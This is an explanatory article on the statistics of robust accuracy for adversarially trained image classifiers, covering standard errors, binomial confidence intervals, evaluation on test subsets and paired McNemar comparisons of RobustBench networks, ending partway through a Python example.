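# Standard errors of robust accuracy, and when a difference between adversarial-training methods is real

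## What robust accuracy is and what makes its estimate uncertain

An image classifier gives an image a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" and "ship", and predicts the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly. Clean accuracy is top-1 accuracy on unaltered images.

A network with high clean accuracy can still misclassify images that someone has altered on purpose. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes changes that are too small for a person to notice but turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example.

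Measuring a network's resistance to small changes in an image requires a threat model, which defines "small" by specifying the set of perturbations an attacker may use. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) expresses this set as all valid images within some distance ε of the original. Under the most common choice of distance, ℓ∞, ε limits the change to each pixel value separately. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move each one up or down by as many as 8 steps. The ℓ2 distance instead limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. Evaluations usually also assume a "white-box" setting, in which the attacker knows the network completely, including its weights.

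### Robust accuracy, defined twice

A network f is robust on an image if it gives the correct label under every perturbation δ in the allowed set Δ. Its robust accuracy is the probability that this happens for an image x with label y from the distribution D, the imagined endless supply from which the test images came:

$$R(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\,\big]$$

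Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, use this definition for two-class problems, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define its complement, the robust error. Nobody can compute R(f), because nobody has the endless supply. What a researcher has is n labelled test images, and from these comes the second definition, an average of zeros and ones:

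$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i$$

z_i is 1 if the network is robust on image i and 0 if it is not. R(f) is a fixed property of the network, while R̂(f) also depends on which images are in the test set. Results tables report R̂, but the claims people base on them are nearly always about R.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the threat model also allows leaving the image unchanged. Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into the natural error (images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation) and the boundary error (images that it classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across a decision boundary). They also construct a toy example in which points lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into cells of width ε whose correct labels alternate. The ideal classifier labels every point correctly, but every point lies within ε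 of a cell with the opposite label, so its clean accuracy is 100% and its robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that gives every point the same label scores 50% on both.

The individual z_i are also hard to determine. Establishing that a network is robust on even one image requires ruling out every perturbation in Δ. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks under the usual distances, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Evaluators instead run attacks, which search for a perturbation that changes the prediction. In practice, z_i = 1 means that no attack they tried succeeded, so the published figure is an upper bound on the exact share for those n images. Certification methods, which prove robustness mathematically, give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true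 value.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside this objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss for the current weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which changes the weights to reduce this worst-case loss. In practice, training can solve both problems only approximately, and it replaces the expectation over D with an average over the training images.

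Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner problem. PGD starts at a random point in the allowed set, works out whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss, moves all the values a small step in those directions, pulls back any that have left the permitted range, and repeats. The training algorithm then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary ones. Because PGD might miss much worse perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. They found that the final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based search would not find much worse perturbations of those images, but it does not prove that none exist.

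TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' method, keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a weighted penalty for the largest change an allowed perturbation can cause in the network's output. According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the penalty is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

### RobustBench, AutoAttack and the test sets

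RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, with a library from which anyone can download many of the networks. Published robustness figures were often too high because each research group chose its own attacks, and weak attacks make a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues therefore set up RobustBench, where they re-evaluate submitted networks themselves, using the same attacks for all.

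Those attacks are the four in AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximize. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead queries the network repeatedly. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust if it survives all four. AutoAttack makes some random choices, but they hardly affect the score. Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation with four random seeds on each of four networks, and the standard deviation of the score was never above 0.018 points.

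RobustBench accepts only classifiers that in general have non-zero gradients, run no optimisation procedure while classifying, and are deterministic. Determinism also simplifies the statistics, because a deterministic network always gives the same output for the same image.

The standard test sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and each has 10,000 test images. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images. Attacking that many images takes a long time, since AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor for one mid-sized CIFAR-10 network. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues therefore drew 5,000 validation images at random, once, and use the same 5,000 for every entry.

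One image thus changes robust accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on CIFAR and 0.02 on the ImageNet leaderboard. In the RobustBench README, whose newest entries date from 2024, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list robust accuracies of 59.68% and 59.56% for the top two ImageNet networks under ℓ∞ perturbations, a difference of six images.

In the CIFAR-10 table in the same file, a network with ordinary training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The TRADES network has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, so its natural error is about 15 points and its boundary error is about 32. The top entry has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

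A tutorial earlier in the README shows how two errors can mix in one number. It loads 50 CIFAR-10 test images and a network that scores 59.53% under the full AutoAttack evaluation. The network labels 46 of the 50 images correctly without an attack, 29 (58%) under a plain PGD attack, and 26 (52%) under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The 52% is below 59.53% because these 50 images were harder than average, since running the missing attacks could only lower the score further. The 58% is closer to 59.53% only by chance, because the weak attack raised the score and partly offset the effect of the harder images.

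### Networks, methods and four sources of error

A leaderboard row reports on one checkpoint, the saved weights of one network from one training run. Someone choosing a network to download and use needs to know which network is better, but someone who plans to train a new one needs to know which training method produces better networks. Because results tables print a method's name beside a network's score, readers can mistake a comparison of networks for a comparison of methods.

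Training involves chance in the initial weights, the order of the images and the starting points of the attacks. A method M therefore defines a probability distribution over networks, and each run draws one network f from it, with robust accuracy R(f). A natural measure for the method is the average of R(f) over this distribution, and a single run gives a sample of size one.

Besides chance, a method's score depends on the network and training data used with it. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 paper, has five rows in the README's ℓ∞ table for CIFAR-10, ranging from 56.66% to 66.56%. The networks differ in architecture, and the best of them used extra training data. Comparing the top result with that of a rival method's small network would mostly measure differences in network size and training data.

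Four things can move a reported robust accuracy away from the quantity of interest:

1. Another draw of test images would have given another score.
2. Another training run would have given another network.
3. A stronger attack might have broken images that now count as robust.
4. Authors who pick their model by its score on the test images will, on average, report too high a score.

The choice of test images and the randomness of training can each make the measured robust accuracy too high or too low. Testing on more images and averaging over more training runs reduce these errors. A weak attack can only raise the score, and choosing a model by its score on the test images raises it on average. The usual error bar accounts for neither bias. Variation between training runs may matter a great deal when evaluating a training method, but it doesn't matter when evaluating one particular network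 that has already been trained.

### Standard error, p-value and power

Suppose network A is robust on 52 of 100 test images and network B on 50 of another 100 from the same source. Is A more robust than B?

If A were tested many times, each time on 100 fresh images, its scores would vary around its true robust accuracy. The standard deviation of those scores is the standard error. For a score near 50% on 100 images, the formula for repeated yes-or-no outcomes gives a standard error of about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the score, so it runs from roughly 42% to 62% for A and from 40% to 60% for B. The "95%" means that, over many repetitions, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value.

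The null hypothesis is that A and B have exactly the same robust accuracy. Both scores vary, so the standard error of their difference is larger than that of either one, at √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The observed gap of 2 points is less than a third of that. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.8, so two equally robust networks would differ by two images or more in about four out of five such tests. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

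The 95% confidence interval for the difference between A and B runs from 12 points in B's favour to 16 points in A's, so the test does not show that they are equally robust. The p-value does not show this either, because it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A test this small is likely to miss all but a large difference.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. If A really were 2 points better, a test with 100 images per network would give a significant result about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% false-positive rate for two identical networks. With 10,000 images per network, the power rises to about 80%. For a true gap of 1 point, which is large by the standards of many published comparisons, it is only about 30%. These figures assume a separate set of images for each network. Researchers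 nearly always test both networks on the same images, which allows an image-by-image comparison that can detect smaller differences.

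## The standard error of one accuracy

The standard error of a robust accuracy depends on two numbers, the accuracy itself and the number of test images. Write p for the network's true robust accuracy R(f) and p̂ for the measured share R̂(f). The outcome z_i on image i is either 1 (robust) or 0, so z_i² always equals z_i and both have the expected value p. The variance of a single z_i is therefore

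$$\operatorname{Var}(z_i)=\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]-\mathbb{E}[z_i]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p)$$

If the n test images are independent draws from D, their variances add up, and the number of robust images has variance np(1−p). Dividing that number by n to get a share divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice p is unknown, so p̂ takes its place. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, gives the same formula for any test whose items are scored 0 or 1.

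The product p(1−p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it is largest at p = 1/2, and the standard error can never exceed 0.5/√n. When accuracy is between 25% and 75%, as it is for most of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the standard error is about 87% of that limit or more. The number of test images alone is therefore enough to estimate it quite well. The table gives the standard error in percentage points, along with the half-width of the 95% interval, which is 1.96 standard errors.

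| Test images | SE at p = 0.5 | 95% half-width | SE at p = 0.7 | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.00 | 9.80 | 4.58 | 8.98 |
| 512 | 2.21 | 4.33 | 2.03 | 3.97 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 3.10 | 1.45 | 2.84 |
| 5,000 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 1.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 50,000 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy, with a standard error of 0.44 points and a 95% interval from 72.85% to 74.57%. Its clean accuracy of 93.68% has a smaller standard error, 0.24 points, because p(1−p) is smaller near 100%. One image changes the robust accuracy by 0.01 points, the last printed digit, which is about 1/44 of its standard error.

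The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many images. Reducing the 95% half-width at p = 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points would take about 960,000 images, or 96 CIFAR-10 test sets.

### Wald, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The interval used so far, p̂ plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, is the Wald interval. It treats p̂ as normally distributed, which is approximately true by the central limit theorem because p̂ is the average of many independent draws. The approximation is poor when p is close to 0 or 1, and the Wald interval then adds further error by computing the standard error from p̂, which may be far from p in relative terms.

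The Wilson interval corrects this. For each candidate value of p, it uses the standard error that the network would have if that candidate were true, and it keeps all candidates that lie within 1.96 such standard errors of p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

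The Clopper–Pearson interval does not use the normal approximation. If k of n images are robust, its lower end is the value of p at which the probability of k or more robust images is 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which the probability of k or fewer is 2.5%. (The lower end is 0 when k = 0, and the upper end is 1 when k = n.) The interval's coverage is at least 95% for every p, but it is usually higher, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

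The choice matters near the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. The network from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* has 89.16% clean accuracy and 0.28% robust accuracy, or 28 robust images. The one from *ClusTR* has 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. For comparison, the TRADES network is in the middle of the range, with 5,308 robust images.

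| Robust images out of 10,000 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.038% | 0% to 0.037% |
| 28 | 0.176% to 0.384% | 0.194% to 0.404% | 0.186% to 0.404% |
| 5,308 | 52.10% to 54.06% | 52.10% to 54.06% | 52.10% to 54.06% |

The choice of interval makes no difference for the TRADES network. For the network with 28 robust images, the Wald interval sits about two images too low, since it is symmetric around p̂ although the plausible values of p are not. For the network with no robust images, the Wald interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the network could not be robust on any image. The count of zero is certain, because a successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, but how the network would do on other images is still uncertain. A network with a true robust accuracy of 0.01% would score zero in about 37% of tests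 with 10,000 images, and the Wald interval would exclude the true value each time.

The bootstrap, which resamples the test images, does not help here because every resample of 10,000 zeros is also 10,000 zeros. For scores in the middle of the range, it reproduces the formula's result, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the Wald interval's problems extend well beyond such extreme cases. They call its coverage "chaotic" and warn against the textbook rules about when it is safe. Because the number of successes is a whole number, a tiny change in p or n can change which outcomes produce an interval that contains p, and the coverage then jumps. With 100 images, the binomial distribution gives the nominal 95% interval a coverage of 87.7%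 if p is 5% and 93.7% if p is 6%. For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian. For larger samples, they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, which is close to a Wald interval computed after adding two successes and two failures. Their later paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002), also compared expected lengths. Agresti–Coull was the longest of the recommended intervals, and the others were shorter than even the Wald interval, except for p near 0 or 1.

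Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, make the same complaint about tests of language models, which often have only tens or hundreds of questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 test sets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. This figure averages over all the accuracies, including those near 0 and 1, where the interval does worst. At a true accuracy of exactly 50%, the binomial distribution gives a coverage of 94.3% for 100 questions, which is close to the nominal 95%.

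Bowyer and colleagues criticize the practice Miller recommends, but their criticism hardly affects a full evaluation on CIFAR-10, and they accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of items. It applies to a quick check on 50 images, to a single ImageNet class, and to any network whose robust accuracy is near zero. They prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one to Clopper–Pearson, which they find too wide. Since the Wilson interval takes no extra work, using it everywhere is simplest. In Python, `scipy.stats.binomtest(28, 10000).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` returns the interval for the network with 28 robust images.

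### Whether a fixed benchmark has sampling error

Everyone who evaluates on CIFAR-10 uses the same 10,000 test images. One might object that there is then no sampling, and so no sampling error for an error bar to show. Repeating the evaluation would give the same score, give or take the 0.02 points that come from AutoAttack's random choices.

The objection is right about R̂(f), the score on these particular 10,000 images, but hardly anyone cares about that score for its own sake. If network A beat network B on the CIFAR-10 test set but lost to it on another 10,000 images that the same people collected in the same way, few researchers would still call A more robust. Their claim was about R(f), and the test set is a sample for estimating R(f), even if nobody ever draws another.

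Miller likewise supposes that the questions in a language-model test come from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions, and he aims to estimate the average score over all of them. This is an assumption for images too, because nobody drew the CIFAR-10 images at random from a well-defined population. At best, the standard error describes how much accuracy would vary with new images from the same collection process. It does not cover photographs from another camera or another decade.

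There is an intermediate case in which the objection is partly right. If an evaluator draws n images at random from a fixed set of N and wants to know the score on that set, the sampling error is real but somewhat smaller than the binomial formula gives, because the sample has already used up part of the population:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{fixed set}}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

Here p is the score on all N images. When n = N the error is zero, which is the objection expressed as algebra. RobustBench uses 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At p = 0.5, a score on those 5,000 has a standard error of 0.67 points as an estimate of the score on the full validation set, and 0.71 points as an estimate of R(f).

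### Duplicate images and balanced classes

The binomial formula assumes independent draws, but image test sets depart from this in at least two ways. They may contain near-duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph, which make the true standard error larger than the formula gives. Their makers also often fixed the number of images per class in advance, which makes the true standard error smaller.

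A network that is robust on one of two nearly identical images is probably robust on the other, so the second image adds little information. Miller deals with the same problem in reading tests, where several questions refer to one passage of text. He groups related items into clusters and adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster c:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\;\sum_{j\in c,\,j\neq i}(z_i-\hat p)(z_j-\hat p)$$

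If items in a cluster tend to succeed and fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows, whereas the products for unrelated items cancel out on average. In tests of Anthropic's language models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. For RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

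Near-duplicate images should do much less damage than DROP's long passages, because they would mostly come in pairs. Suppose that a share d of the test images belongs to pairs, and that both images in a pair always have the same outcome. Each such image then contributes one extra term of about p(1−p), and the standard error grows by a factor of √(1+d). If a tenth of the images had a twin, this would be 5%, and a standard error of 0.50 points would become 0.52. Even if every image had a twin, the factor would be √2, or about 1.41. Anyone with a list of the duplicates and the outcome for each image can compute the exact correction. (Test images that also occur in the training set are a different problem. They raise the score, which no standard error can show.)

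The CIFAR-10 test set has exactly 1,000 images of each class. If the images were drawn at random, one test set might contain 1,040 cats and another 960, and the score would vary slightly because cats are hard to classify robustly. Fixed class sizes remove that part of the variation.

Let there be K classes with n/K images each, and let p_k be the true robust accuracy on class k, so that p is the average of the p_k. The score is the average of K independent class scores, and the variance of each is p_k(1−p_k) divided by n/K. Hence

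$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n/K}=\frac{1}{n}\Big[p-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k^2\Big]$$

The average of the p_k² is p² plus the variance of the p_k, which we can call V. This gives the stratified standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{stratified}}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)-V}{n}}$$

The reduction in the standard error depends on how much the classes differ, and on CIFAR-10 they differ a great deal. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, trained a network with Mądry and colleagues' method and attacked it with PGD. Its robust accuracy was 71.6% on automobiles, 25.3% on cats and 52.1% on average. The variance between classes was 224.3 squared percentage points, so V is 0.0224. Subtracting this from p(1−p) = 0.2496 lowers the standard error for 10,000 images from 0.50 to 0.48 percentage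 points. For the three other training methods that Tian and colleagues tested with PGD, including TRADES, the standard error falls by between 4.8% and 5.5%.

So the binomial formula slightly overestimates the standard error here, and a near-duplicate rate of about 10% would cancel the difference. Leaving out both corrections is reasonable for a CIFAR-10 score. Class-wise scores need more care because each is computed from only 1,000 images. The 25.3% score for cats has a standard error of 1.4 points, almost three times that of the overall score.

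### Testing on a subset

Attacks are slow, so evaluators often attack only some of the test images. The 2020 experiments that introduced AutoAttack used 1,000 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points. RobustBench uses 5,000, which lowers the maximum to 0.7 points.

Evaluators cut the number of test images most for purification defences, in which a generative model cleans up each image before the classifier sees it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents one called DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image to mask any perturbation, then removes the noise step by step with a diffusion model. Classifying one CIFAR-10 image this way took 10.56 seconds, about 190 times as long as the 0.055 seconds it took without purification, and an attack has to repeat the process many times. Nie and colleagues therefore measured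 robust accuracy on a fixed random set of 512 images for DiffPure and most of the adversarially trained networks they compared it with.

At 60% robust accuracy, testing on 512 images gives a 95% interval from about 56% to 64%. About 40 of the 99 entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table fall in that range. With 10,000 images, the interval would run from 59% to 61% and contain eight entries.

Nie and colleagues checked the 512-image subset by running AutoAttack on it against networks with known RobustBench scores and comparing the results. They report that the two scores differed by less than 1.5 points for most networks and that the relative performance of the methods stayed the same. They conclude that evaluating on the subset is efficient and effective.

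Their tables list 25 such pairs of scores, enough to check this conclusion against what chance alone would produce. For the 21 CIFAR-10 pairs, the formula for a sample from a fixed set, with n = 512 and N = 10,000, gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2.1 points, depending on the network's accuracy. For the four ImageNet pairs, where RobustBench's own score comes from a sample of 5,000, the standard error of the gap is 2.0 to 2.3 points.

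A gap of 1.5 points is less than one standard error in every case. Chance alone would make about 14 of the 25 gaps smaller than 1.5 points, and 16 are. The other nine range from 1.68 to 3.01 points, and the largest is for a CIFAR-10 network that scores 56.17% on the full test set and 59.18% on the subset. The gaps are therefore about as large as one would expect from an ordinary random sample of 512 images. They give no reason to think that a score from 512 images is more precise than the formula implies.

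The gaps are also mostly in the same direction. Ten of the 11 CIFAR-10 networks tested under ℓ∞ perturbations scored higher on the subset than on the full test set, and the average gain over all 11 was 1.2 points. All four ImageNet networks also scored higher on the subset. Robust networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, so a sample with fewer of those images raises nearly all of their scores. This shared error partly cancels when two networks are compared on the same images, so a subset can be better for ranking networks than for estimating each one's accuracy.

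The claim about relative performance is nearly right. Nie and colleagues group the networks by architecture, and these groups contain 49 pairs that can be ranked. The 512-image subset reverses the order of three pairs, all among the nine whose scores on the full 10,000 images differ by less than a point. In one of the three, a network that is 0.35 points behind on the full set is 1.36 points ahead on the subset. The 40 pairs with larger differences all keep their order.

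None of this overturns the paper's main result. DiffPure beat the best comparable CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra data by about 5 points on the same 512 images, and a lead of that size is much less likely to be due to the choice of images. (Whether the attack was strong enough is a separate question, since purification makes gradients hard to compute.) The evidence is weaker for DiffPure's 7.68-point lead on ImageNet with the DeiT-S architecture. The rival method's score comes from the paper that introduced it, so the two methods were not necessarily tested on the same images. The ImageNet subset raised the scores of all four networks in the check by 0.7 to 2.9 points, and this effect may account for some of DiffPure's lead.

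A published error bar can also mislead. Nie and colleagues report DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.64 ± 0.39%. The binomial standard error for 512 images at that accuracy is 2.0 percentage points, so the 0.39 doesn't include the variation from the choice of images. DiffPure is random, and the same image may survive one attempt and fail the next, so 0.39 is probably the standard deviation across repeated runs on the same images.

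Miller's analysis shows how the two errors fit together. Let x_i be the probability that the defence withstands the attack on image i, and suppose that an evaluator repeats the test K times on the same n images and averages the results. The variance of the average is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\operatorname{Var}(x_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{K}\Big]$$

Repetition shrinks only the second term. The first comes from the choice of images, so only more images can reduce it. If 0.39 points is the variation between runs, the second term makes up about 4% of the variance of a single run (0.39² divided by 2.0²). Even unlimited repetitions would then leave the standard error at almost 2 points.

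*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, July 2026), a purification paper, still uses 512 random test images per dataset, citing Nie and colleagues among others, and averages the results over five random seeds. Its best version reaches 62.13% on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack. The standard error of that figure is still about 2.1 points if the five seeds share the same images, or about 1 point if each seed has its own draw of 512.

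The lead over the best rival in that table is 6.4 points, so the main result does not depend on such details, but other results in the paper do. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, one version of the method scores 66.38% under ℓ2 perturbations and a rival scores 65.70%. That 0.68-point difference is three or four images out of 512. On CIFAR-100, the same version trails another rival by 0.06 points, which is less than one image and can only arise from averaging.

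Dou and colleagues also compare their method with adversarial training. For one adversarially trained network, they give a clean accuracy of 87.33% and a robust accuracy of 60.73%, exactly the figures on RobustBench, which come from all 10,000 images. The same network scored 61.72% on Nie and colleagues' subset. When a new method is tested on 512 images and compared with a full-set score, the choice of images alone can shift the comparison by a point or two in either direction. Running the older network on the same 512 images avoids this problem and takes little compute, because a network without purification is fast to attack.

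## Comparing two trained networks on the same images

In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table as of April 2026, the fourth-ranked network has a robust accuracy of 71.07% and the fifth 70.69%, a difference of 38 images. The fourth comes from *Robust Principles* and the fifth from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, both conference papers from 2023. Both networks had 50 million synthetic images as extra training data, their architectures are variants of one design, and their clean accuracies differ by two images. In an older copy of the table, which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini reproduces, the two networks ranked first and second with the same 38-image gap.

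Call the higher-scoring network A and the other one B. If each had its own set of n test images, their chance errors would be independent and the variances would add:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

For the two RobustBench entries, the standard error of the gap is 0.64 points. The z-score is the gap divided by its standard error, 0.38/0.64, or about 0.59, which is below the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.55, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.88 points in B's favour to 1.64 points in A's.

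RobustBench attacked both networks on the same 10,000 images, so their accuracies share part of their chance error, and that part cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. The unpaired formula does not account for this, so it usually overstates the standard error of the difference.

### The paired standard error

A paired comparison looks at each image in turn. Write A_i and B_i for the outcomes of the two networks on image i, with 1 for robust and 0 for not robust, and let y_i = A_i − B_i. Let b be the number of images on which only A is robust and c the number on which only B is. Then y_i is 1 on b images, −1 on c images and 0 on all the others, and its average is the gap in accuracy:

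$$\Delta=\frac{b-c}{n}$$

The square of y_i is 1 whenever exactly one network is robust and 0 otherwise, so its average is the disagreement rate d = (b + c)/n. The variance of y_i is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

When two networks have similar robust accuracy, Δ² is negligible. For a gap of 0.38 points it is 0.000014, so the standard error is effectively √(d/n). Images that both networks classify correctly under attack, or that both get wrong, add nothing to the gap or to its variance.

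Suppose the two RobustBench networks disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 images. The counts b and c must differ by 38, so b is 519 and c is 481. The standard error is 0.32 points, half the unpaired value, and the 95% interval runs from −0.24 to 1.00 points.

The paired and unpaired formulas differ by a covariance:

$$d-\Delta^2=p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A_i,B_i)$$

If the networks fail independently, the covariance is zero and the two formulas agree. If they have about the same accuracy p and their outcomes have correlation ρ, then d is about 2p(1−p)(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and shrinks the standard error by 29%. Miller gives the same decomposition for language models and calls the gain "free", because it takes no extra data. (His worked example puts the reduction at a correlation of 0.5 at one third. That is a slip, since his own figures, a variance of 1/12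 for each model and a covariance of 1/24, give one half.)

The corrections for near-duplicate images and for fixed class sizes also apply to the paired case, with y_i in place of the single outcome. The class-size correction will usually be tiny, because classes that are hard for one network tend to be hard for the other, so the accuracy gap between them varies less across classes than the accuracies do.

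### McNemar's test

The standard significance test for paired yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's. If A and B have the same true robust accuracy, an image on which they disagree is equally likely to favour either. Given b + c disagreements, b then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The simplest version of the test uses the normal approximation to this coin-tossing distribution:

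$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

It is almost the same as dividing Δ by the paired standard error, except that Δ² drops out because the null hypothesis sets the true gap to zero. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that the bootstrap, here resampling whole images with both outcomes attached, also leads to this result when the gap is small.

The exact version adds up the coin-tossing probabilities directly. Its two-sided p-value is twice the probability of a count as low as the smaller of b and c:

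$$p_{\text{exact}}=2\sum_{x=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{x}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

"Exact" sounds like the safest choice, but it makes the test too cautious. Counts are whole numbers, so the test can rarely have a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, and it always errs on the low side. The mid-p version compensates by counting only half the probability of the observed result in each tail:

$$p_{\text{mid}}=p_{\text{exact}}-\binom{b+c}{b}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

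(These two formulas are for b ≠ c. When the counts are equal, there is no gap to test.)

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-positive rate of each version in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, at a nominal level of 5%. The exact test averaged 2.0%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The normal test averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but its highest rate was 5.37%. They recommend the mid-p test and accept the normal test where slightly exceeding the nominal level does no harm. They advise against ever reporting the exact test or the normal test with a "continuity correction", which subtracts 1 from |b − c| to approximate the exact test.

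The choice of version matters when there are few disagreements, even if the test set is large. RobustBench's two best ImageNet networks differ by six correctly classified images out of 5,000. If they disagreed on eight images, seven in favour of the leader and one against, the p-value would be 0.034 with the normal version, 0.039 with mid-p and 0.070 with the exact test. Fagerland and colleagues report these values for a medical example with the same counts. With ten disagreements, eight against two, no version would reach significance. With the hypothetical 519 and 481 on CIFAR-10, the p-value is 0.23 with the normal and mid-p versions and 0.24 with the exact one.

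### Computing the test from saved outcomes

The test needs one vector of zeros and ones per network. Evaluation code often prints only the average, so the evaluator has to save the outcome for each image as well. The rest takes a few lines of Python:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binom, norm

A = np.load("network_a.npy").astype(int)   # 1 = robust, 0 = not
B = np.load("network_b.npy").astype(int)   # same images, same order

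n = len(A)
b = int(np.sum((A == 1) & (B == 0)))       # only A robust
c = int(np.sum((A == 0) & (B == 1)))       # only B robust
gap = (b - c) / n
d = (b + c) / n

se = np.sqrt((d - gap**2) / n)
interval = (gap - 1.96 * se, gap + 1.96 * se)

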